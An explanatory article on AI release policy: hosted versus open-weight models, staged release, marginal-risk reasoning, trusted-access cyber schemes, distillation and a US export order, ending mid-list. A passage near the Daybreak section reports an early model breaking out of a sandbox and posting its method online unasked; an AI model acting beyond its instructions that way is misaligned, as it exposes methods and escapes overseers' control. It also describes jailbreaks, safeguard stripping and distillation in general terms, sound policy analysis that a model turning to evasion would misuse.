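# Release policy for hosted AI models and for downloadable model weights

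## What changes when a model's weights can be downloaded

After training an AI model, a developer has to decide how others can use it. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI does with most of its GPT models. Or it can publish the file that contains the model and let anyone run it, as Meta has done with Llama and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have done with R1 and Qwen. Release policy consists of the company practices, government orders and laws that affect this choice. Much of the debate about it arises because a company can change or shut off a service it runs but cannot recall a file that strangers have already copied.

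### From a request to a copy

The downloaded file contains the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A language model converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every possible next fragment of text. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights store both the information the model learned and its trained habit of refusing some requests, so anyone with the file and enough computing power has a working model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of researchers, uses "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download. "Open source" usually also means that the training code is public and the licence is permissive. Llama does not meet that standard because Meta restricts its use and withholds the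 training code.

Customers of a hosted model don't receive its weights. Suppose an accountant uses software to summarize a contract. The software sends the text to the developer's API, the interface through which customers' programs reach the model, along with a key that identifies the account. The developer's server checks the key and the account's usage limits. Filters may screen the text for signs of misuse before it reaches the model, and may also screen the answer. The server then returns the answer and usually keeps a record. The developer can change any of these steps for every customer at once.

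The controls a developer places on a hosted model do not bind someone with a downloaded copy. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the holder can copy the model, modify it, host it independently or pass it on. The holder can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to add abilities or remove refusals. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) distinguish three places where the copy may run: the holder's own machines, a rented general-purpose cloud, or a company that specialises in hosting models. By default, the developer does not see the requests in any of the three.

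Hardware limits who can run a downloaded model. Some open-weight models fit on a personal device, while others need specialised equipment (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the risk of misuse of the largest models to concentrate among well-resourced groups. The framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the Chinese developer Z.AI. But the framework also notes that one capable team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people without that skill to download.

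### Which controls need the only copy

The simplest way to control the use of a model is to refuse some people access. A developer that hosts its model can ask for identification, block a country or admit only customers it has vetted, and these restrictions hold because there is no other way to reach the model. A developer that publishes weights can put conditions on the first download, but they no longer control who gets the model once a recipient shares the file. A developer that hosts its model can also suspend the account of a customer who breaks the rules, but suspension cannot stop someone who runs a local copy.

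Filters are separate programs that run alongside the model. A developer can publish them with the weights, and Tse and colleagues think this is worth doing because filters prevent some accidents and deter unsophisticated users. But whoever runs the model decides whether to run the filter, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe disabling it as trivial. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so every copy includes it, though further training can remove it.

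A developer can log requests only if they pass through its machines. Other controls depend on these logs, because a developer cannot suspend an abuser it has not noticed. Once the weights are published, the developer has to rely on indirect signs, such as abuse of similar hosted models or modified versions that turn up on public sites. Even with logs, abuse can be hard to recognize. A request to find weak points in software can look the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that developers of hosted models can reliably tell the two apart.

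The developer of an open-weight model can write a corrected version as quickly as anyone, and so can its users, but the developer can't make everyone switch to it because other people have copies of the old one. Withdrawing the model is even less effective. The developer can delete its download page, and a model host such as Hugging Face, a site that stores weights for the public, can remove its copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts such removals as a significant barrier for many casual misusers. Determined misusers can look for a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

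Precautions that a developer takes before releasing a model's weights remain useful after others have copies. The developer can test the model and leave hazardous material out of the training data so that there is less dangerous knowledge to unlock. Controls on hosted models are also imperfect. Customers have used fine-tuning services to override the safeguards of hosted models, and attackers still get past filters and refusals at a high rate. A developer that holds the only copy can respond to misuse, but this helps little if it responds slowly or doesn't monitor for misuse.

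### A flaw found on day 30

Suppose a developer releases a chat model and learns 30 days later that, in long conversations, the model encourages users who mention self-harm.

If a hosted model has a flaw, the developer can add a filter within hours to catch the affected conversations. It can also send all traffic back to an earlier version while it retrains the new one. Its logs, if it kept them, show roughly how many people encountered the flaw and which accounts they used. Every customer then gets the corrected model without doing anything. In April 2025, OpenAI reverted to the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. A rollback prevents further conversations with the flawed version, but it cannot undo earlier ones.

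If the weights are public, the developer can retrain the model just as fast. It then publishes version 1.1, marks version 1.0 as unsafe, and asks model hosts to remove the old file and cloud companies that run it to switch. Many will do so, but a firm that fine-tuned version 1.0 on its own records has a reason to delay, because it must repeat the fine-tuning on version 1.1 and test its product again. Models that other people derived from version 1.0 and published under new names keep the flaw until their makers act. Some copies are on private disks, and the developer has no list of the people to notify. If attackers can exploit the flaw, they also learn from the warning which version to keep.

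Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI had no way to roll back. It has more than three million downloads a month, and part of the difficulty is that nobody knows how many of those copies are in use. One advantage of open weights is that a hospital running its own copy can add a filter or retrain the model itself, without waiting for the developer to agree that there is a problem.

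### Between hosting and publication

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options for releasing a model into six levels, with examples from systems of the time.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over a planned period | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
| Hosted | An app or web page | Midjourney |
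| Cloud or API | Access for their own software, sometimes with fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Unlike the other options, staged release is a path through the levels. It usually starts with API access for trusted partners or the public, while the developer looks for dangerous features and perhaps trains the model further. The developer then publishes the weights only if it is confident that they pose minimal systemic risk, the condition given in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024). Until the weights are published, the developer has all the controls of a hosted model.

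Fine-tuning through an API adds a release stage just short of publishing the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker. Customers bring their own data and control the training, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* concedes that this allows worse misuse than an ordinary API does, but rates the risk below that of publication because the provider can still monitor use and revoke access. It does not require the stages to end in published weights, and it leaves open what evidence should justify each step. Deciding what evidence is enough is the hard part of any staged scheme, and a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to move to the next stage on a fixed schedule instead.

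Other forms of release allow downloads but attach conditions. In a gated download, people apply and the developer approves them one by one. Solaiman judges this an unreliable technical barrier, since approved users can send the weights to colleagues, though it does slow the spread. A licence with use limits permits download but forbids certain uses. Such terms can matter to a company with lawyers and a reputation, but malicious users can ignore them, and people often leave them out when uploading a derivative.

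Developers that publish a model's weights can regain some oversight of its use when customers run it through a third-party cloud service, such as Together or Amazon Bedrock. The company hosting the model knows which model its customers are using, and the developer may be able to arrange monitoring with that company. This monitoring covers only people who choose to rent from that company.

### GPT-2 and LLaMA

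OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator. It first published only a small version with 124 million parameters, or weights, and withheld the full model for fear of misuse. It released a medium version in May, a large one with 774 million parameters in August, and the full model, with 1,558 million, in November. According to OpenAI's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the pauses gave time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI still held that malicious use of the 774-million version, or a finding by one of its research partners, could change its plan for releasing the full model, though it could not have taken back the versions it had already released.

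When OpenAI made its final release of GPT-2, it reported no strong evidence of misuse and acknowledged that motivated actors could build such models without its help. Several outside researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned whether the fanfare was warranted. His doubt looks fair for GPT-2 itself, but developers of far more capable systems now use versions of the staged release procedure.

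In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Early in March, somebody posted the files for peer-to-peer download, and the application process then did little to control who could get them. The leak required only one recipient willing to share the files, with no break-in at Meta. Kapoor and colleagues cite it as a demonstration that restrictions on who may use a set of weights are hard to enforce. The weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, also leaked in 2022, 12 days after the company opened a hosted version.

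A hosted model can also become downloadable through theft, perhaps without the testing that would have preceded a planned release. As of December 2025 there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that current security may not withstand sophisticated attackers.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging how much it matters if a particular set of weights becomes public by looking at marginal risk, the additional harm that open models make possible beyond what closed models and older technology, such as web search, already allow. A model that explains how a virus spreads adds little risk if an encyclopedia explains the same thing.

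"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" proposes a six-step method for assessing the risk of misuse. The analyst first identifies a specific threat and who would carry it out. The second and third steps are to establish how much of that harm already occurs without open models and what defences exist against it. The fourth is to present evidence that open models add to the harm, and the fifth is to assess how easily new defences could counter the added harm. The last is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. The paper checks seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and finds six of them incomplete.

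They also assessed two cases. The marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people was considerable, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and run them on a laptop or even a phone. The marginal risk of automated searches for software vulnerabilities was low, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. The second finding is now dated. It depended on there being no dramatic change in the balance between attack and defence, but in April 2026 Anthropic reported that a hosted model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities and written working exploits for them. The method still applies, but an analyst would now have to repeat the assessment.

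The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right measure for open models. The main objection is that small increments add up. In a hypothetical case, a certain kind of attack succeeds 100 times a year, and a rule allows any release that adds no more than five. If each developer measures from the level after the previous release, 20 releases that each add five would all pass, even though together they double the number of successful attacks. If developers measured from the original 100 instead, the second release would fail because it would bring the total increase to ten.

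Assessments of marginal risk depend a lot on the baseline, and developers do not agree on one. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a fixed baseline, the world before modern AI, from a moving one that includes the riskiest models already available, and finds that company policies are inconsistent about which they use. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some policies let a company relax its own precautions once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) had already described how a related practice could lead each company to behave recklessly, partly because it expects the others to. For open weights in particular, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparison with a developer's own previous open release as a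 slippery slope.

Thinking Machines used a moving baseline for Inkling, the open-weight model it released in July 2026, judging its risk against that of models already available. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned a version to stop refusing harmful requests. The results were in line with those of other downloadable models, and Thinking Machines concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. The comparison supports that conclusion, but it would not reveal whether publishing the earlier models was a mistake. Irreversibility makes the problem worse. If a developer publishes weights because they seem no riskier than a rival's hosted model, the rival can later withdraw its model, but the weights stay public.

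A fixed baseline, however, can block a release that changes nothing because other models have already made the harm possible. Tse and colleagues recommend assessing each release and periodically reviewing whether the cumulative trend has moved the threshold. Reporting both figures would take developers little effort and would show which one a decision is based on.

### What each form of release offers

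*Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) summarises a letter in favour of open weights that Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed in the summer of 2026. Several of the usual arguments for open weights concern who holds the data. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send confidential records to anyone, and a business can adapt the model to its own material. *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (Axios, 2026) also mentions control over hosting and costs as an advantage.

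Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so open weights could increase competition by letting smaller firms, and speakers of languages that large developers neglect, start from a finished model. Kapoor and colleagues accept this for companies that build applications but doubt that it will make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated. They also say that open weights are enough for only some research. Some work on how models function internally is impossible without the weights, and scientists cannot repeat an experiment on a hosted model that its developer has retired. Other questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also require the training data, which most open-weight developers keep private.

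People who have built on a downloaded model can keep using it if the developer changes its prices, loses interest or closes. Hosted models can be withdrawn, as happened in 2026 when a US government order took two hosted Claude models offline. The benefit of keeping a downloaded model cannot be separated from the main risk, which is that nobody can take a copy away from a criminal either.

When a developer hosts a model, customers need no specialised hardware, and the developer can learn from their feedback and spread its costs over many users. Solaiman also values hosting for safety, because developers can give researchers access while tracking what they do and limiting how fast they can send requests. But one company then decides what the model will do and for whom.

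Hosting a model before releasing its weights also gives defenders time. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the gap between closed and open models as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best hosted systems can fix weaknesses before models with similar hacking ability can be downloaded. In July 2026 it estimated that gap at four to seven months.

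## Claude Mythos Preview, a hosted model for vetted users only

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model so far, and said it would not offer the model to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic kept the model hosted and gave access only to selected organisations that would use it for cyber defence, under a scheme called Project Glasswing.

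### The findings behind the decision

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way to use it. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, was good at finding vulnerabilities but rarely exploited them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Opus 4.6 with Mythos Preview on vulnerabilities in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

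Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on the model's tests, reports that nearly all of the 181 successes against Firefox used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. The test setup also left out the browser's sandbox, which separates a malicious page from the rest of the computer. When the testers removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across the tests, it could exploit four separate flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and only unreliably.

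Mythos Preview also found flaws in current software. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash machines over the network. The whole search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This may be the most important finding for a release decision, because it means an attacker would no longer need the skill that such work used to demand. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. The ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other developers can expect to reach it too.

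Outside tests showed a large advance with clear limits. In one, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. But the network had weak security and nobody defending it. The model failed in a simulation of industrial control systems, and it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from its predecessors, and Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that it could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. The research group Epoch AI gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found a major advance in writing exploits.

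Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic was most worried about the model's ability to combine partial exploits into a complete attack. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts this with GPT-2, whose effects OpenAI could only guess at. Anthropic could point to specific exploits, but its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous abilities, did not require it to withhold the model. Another developer with the same test results and similar rules could have released its model.

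### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Concentrating on these organisations makes sense because their software is widely used, and a repair to Linux or a browser protects everyone who installs the update, including people without access to the model. Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

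The terms limited partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic vetted them and monitored their use with probes, small classifiers that check a model's internal calculations for signs of misuse. The probes sorted suspicious activity into three categories. Prohibited use, such as writing a computer worm, is almost never innocent. High-risk dual use, such as writing an exploit, is sometimes legitimate but can do serious damage. Ordinary dual use, such as looking for vulnerabilities, is usually legitimate.

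The probes did not block any of it. Defenders often need an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and Anthropic decided it could rely on vetting the few users beforehand and responding quickly afterwards. For a public model of similar ability, Anthropic planned to block prohibited uses and most high-risk ones.

In June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also gained access. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Verifying, reporting and fixing the flaws had become harder than finding them. As of April, maintainers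 had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's own researchers had found with the model. Early access gives defenders a head start, but attackers can still exploit a flaw until a fix is written and the software's users install it.

### One model in two versions

On June 9, Anthropic released a model of this class to the public by selling one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, for everyone, has filters that cover hacking, biology and chemistry, while Claude Mythos 5, for vetted users, runs without some of them. Glasswing partners got a version without the hacking filters, and Anthropic planned another for selected biology researchers.

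If the filters on Fable 5 detect a sensitive subject in a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the answer and the user sees a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor guide to how often it happens to security researchers and biologists, whose ordinary work falls within the filtered subjects. At launch, most biology and chemistry requests went to the older model, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had set the filters broadly enough that they catch some harmless requests.

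Anthropic had also tested whether people could get around its safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report, produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works across many harmful requests. AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such techniques out, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can notice an attacker before attacks reach a large scale. It needs records to do that, so it began keeping all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers.

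This way of releasing a model depends on hosting, because anyone who had the weights could run the model without the filters that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5. A US export order soon took both versions offline temporarily, but Anthropic kept the arrangement. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the current public version, Fable 5.2, and the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, are again the same underlying model.

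### How trusted access works

At first, Anthropic selected its partners. In October 2026 it opened a broader application process and began moving existing Glasswing members to the highest of three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
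| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants first verify their identity. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. Applicants then describe their security work, and those who want Red Team Access must support the description with evidence. A testing firm, for example, can cite a professional accreditation or a public record that credits it with finding a vulnerability. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently and warns that a screenshot usually isn't enough.

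Applicants must also meet security requirements. Every organisation must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and must replace its API keys at least every seven days. The two higher tiers also require background checks and devices that the organisation controls. Without such rules, a criminal could bypass the vetting by stealing a vetted user's account.

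After a company is approved, an administrator usually has to switch on access for particular teams. On Anthropic's API platform, a company that exceeds the user limit for a higher tier loses access in every team until it is back within the limit. Filters still check requests, but the tier determines what they let through. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. Approval for security work leaves the biology filters in place.

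Anthropic retains the data of most participants, and its staff can review conversations that automated systems flag. The scheme is restricted on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, because Bedrock doesn't yet support this human review. Some organisations are exempt from data retention and can keep that exemption in the scheme. The exemption protects confidential code but leaves investigators with less to examine if something goes wrong. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

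A security firm needs separate approval to use the model for clients. In the standard arrangement, the firm's staff operate the model and give the client a finished report or repair. The client can't send requests to the model or see its raw answers. If clients could, they would be using the model without having been vetted.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched its own scheme, Daybreak, in May 2026. CyberScoop reported that it started with three levels: GPT-5.5 for general use, the same model with trusted access for verified defenders, and a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for specialized work such as penetration testing. In August, OpenAI reorganized access for approved users into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

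The tiers relax different safeguards. Blue removed the external filters that screen hacking requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI offered at the time, but the model had still learned to refuse some of those requests. Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version that OpenAI trained further to refuse less and to perform better on certain hacking tasks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each option completed a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference on these requests because almost all of the restriction came from refusals built into the model's weights. OpenAI intends Blue for defensive jobs such as malware analysis, which this test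 did not measure.

Daybreak's other controls resemble Anthropic's. OpenAI checks users' identities, monitors their use and requires them to make legal promises about the purpose of their work. Since September, individual members have had to use hardware security keys, physical devices that prove who is logging in. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Customers cannot resell access or build it into products for others. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract does not guarantee approval.

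OpenAI has also tightened access as its models have improved. Users approved for Blue get fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol and the first GPT-6 models, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer is approved for Red. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval beyond Red. A defender whose approval covered the best available model in August could therefore find in November that it covered only an older one.

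Vetting users cannot prevent the model from causing harm that they did not intend. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Mythos Preview followed an instruction to break out of a sandbox, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked to. OpenAI names such misbehaviour as a risk of reduced safeguards and advises Daybreak customers to run security work in isolated environments and monitor what the model does there.

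### What monitoring caught and missed

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says that a small group got in through a contractor's environment, and that Anthropic had found no effect on its core systems. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported on April 23 that the group had used the model continuously since its release and still had access. The group had reportedly not carried out any cyberattacks.

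For about two weeks, neither the vetting nor the monitoring removed these users. One reason may be that the probes detect dangerous requests, so they are unlikely to flag unauthorized people who make harmless ones. Detecting these people requires comparing each account with the list of people who are supposed to use it. This is harder with contractors, because their staff work partly outside the developer's own systems.

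The incident was less serious than the LLaMA leak because there is no sign that the group obtained the weights, and Anthropic could still cut off its access.

Monitoring caught a larger operation, but only after it had collected a great deal of data. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so this activity is hard to spot from a single account. The pattern becomes clear when an investigator compares many accounts and finds the same kinds of request repeated in huge numbers, all aimed at a few valuable skills.

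### Distillation

Anthropic says the three companies wanted the answers to train their own models. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions or tasks, saves its answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The second model gains some of the first one's abilities without its developer seeing the original weights. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic objected to the fake accounts, which broke its terms of service and its ban on use from certain regions.

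Distillation is a problem for any policy that relies on keeping a model hosted. Even if a developer's weights never leak, another company can train its own model on the answers the developer sells and reproduce some of the original's abilities. If that company publishes its weights, anyone can download a model with those abilities. The new model may also lack the original's safeguards, since its developer decides which answers to train on and what refusal training to add.

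AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down the alleged total by company. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges, mostly about agentic coding, in which a model does programming tasks with little supervision. Moonshot accounted for more than 3.4 million, on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, had about 150,000 (roughly 1% of the total), aimed at Claude's reasoning.

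These counts measure how much the companies took from Claude, but not how much it helped them. Finding that out would require comparing each company's model with a version trained without Claude's answers, which only the companies could do. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict AI models further. If Chinese developers owe most of their progress to their own research, stopping distillation would delay them only a little, while stricter identity checks would inconvenience every customer.

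Anthropic responded in February by building classifiers to detect distillation, sharing technical signs of it with other companies and the authorities, and checking educational and research accounts more strictly. With Fable 5 it added a defence that acts during the conversation. When a filter flags possible distillation, Opus 4.8 answers in place of the stronger model. This reduces what a distiller can gain without cutting off customers flagged by mistake. But the distiller still receives answers from a very capable model, so the defence protects only the abilities that the stronger model has beyond those of Opus 4.8.

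Vetted access also limits distillation of the restricted versions, since a company has to prove its identity before it can collect their outputs. The public versions remain easier targets because they have to be open to large numbers of customers, who pay for the same coding and reasoning skills that the three companies allegedly wanted.

### Who chooses the defenders

Trusted access lets AI companies influence who gets the best tools for defending against cyberattacks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security companies used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access to models. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security vendors, were Glasswing partners from the first day, while rivals outside the scheme had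 no access to the model. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell access to the models they restrict, so they have commercial reasons to favour some customers over others.

In June, about 200 organisations had access to Claude Mythos Preview or were about to get it, but Anthropic wrote that month that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

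Anthropic's main reply is that a general release would have immediately given attackers the same abilities, before anyone had fixed the flaws. That is a good argument for restricting the model, but not for letting the developer choose who gets access. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. As of December, the company still decided on applications, and the US government took part in reviews for the highest tier.

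People can benefit from the model without access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run the model in the background and give the user only a specific result, such as a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The user can't ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software, which many organisations use. These measures meet much of the need of a company that wants to fix its own code, but they do less for a researcher who needs to explore an unfamiliar system by trial and error.

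The application process has made the choice of users less arbitrary than lobbying did. Anthropic publishes its requirements, and a rejected applicant can try again after seven days. But applicants can't control some of the reasons for refusal. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an organisation operates, including the risk that someone could force the organisation to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A hospital in a country that Anthropic considers risky might meet every technical requirement and still be refused, and would then have to defend itself with a weaker model.

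Such a hospital may be able to get a similar model without Anthropic's approval. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and GLM-5.3, whose weights anyone can download, has since come close to Mythos Preview. Both the defenders Anthropic turned away and the attackers it was trying to keep out can use GLM-5.3.

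## The US order that took two hosted Claude models offline

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic decided who could use its strongest models, but in June 2026 the US government overruled it. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, and Anthropic disabled both for every customer. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to take a commercial AI product off the market. The order took effect within hours because the models were hosted. Its legal basis was doubtful, and no court has ruled on it.

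### From the first letter to the last

The dispute began with researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They found a jailbreak for Fable 5's safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

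Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday, June 12. The licence requirement covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company did not comply.

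Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A customer's location is a poor substitute, because a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in Seattle counts as a foreign person and an American on holiday in Paris does not. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic shut both models down for everyone and left its older models running.

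| Date (2026) | What happened | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both models | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce requires a licence for all foreign persons | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 | A second letter exempts "certain trusted partners" | No customers | More than 100 US institutions |
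| June 30 | A third letter ends the licence requirement for both models | No customers until the next day | US organisations that the government had approved |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores Fable 5 | The public, worldwide | The same US organisations, while talks on other partners continue |

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. That sequence is understandable because Mythos 5 was limited to a short list of vetted users, while Fable 5 was open to anyone with an account. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) quotes the second letter, which exempted the organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5 in the letter.

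Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer. After Lutnick dropped the licence requirement, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which domestic and international partners could use Mythos 5 again, so officials kept some influence over the choice without a formal order. Semafor had earlier reported US concern that Anthropic had given the model to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

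### What changed in between

Anthropic trained a new classifier to catch the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests, as it does for Fable 5's other filters. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, so the settlement inconvenienced programmers.

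The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, one part of the Commerce Department rated highly the safeguards that another part had treated as grounds for a worldwide ban.

Anthropic also made four commitments. It would give government partners expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that the partners could test both before a broad release. It would promptly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a shared, voluntary industry standard. The law firm Steptoe describes the main promises as conditions of Fable 5's return, while Anthropic presents them as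 an extension of nearly two years of cooperation. Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse while its best product was offline.

One further proposal addresses the disagreement that led to the order. Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, since the industry had no common way to describe it. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

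- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do
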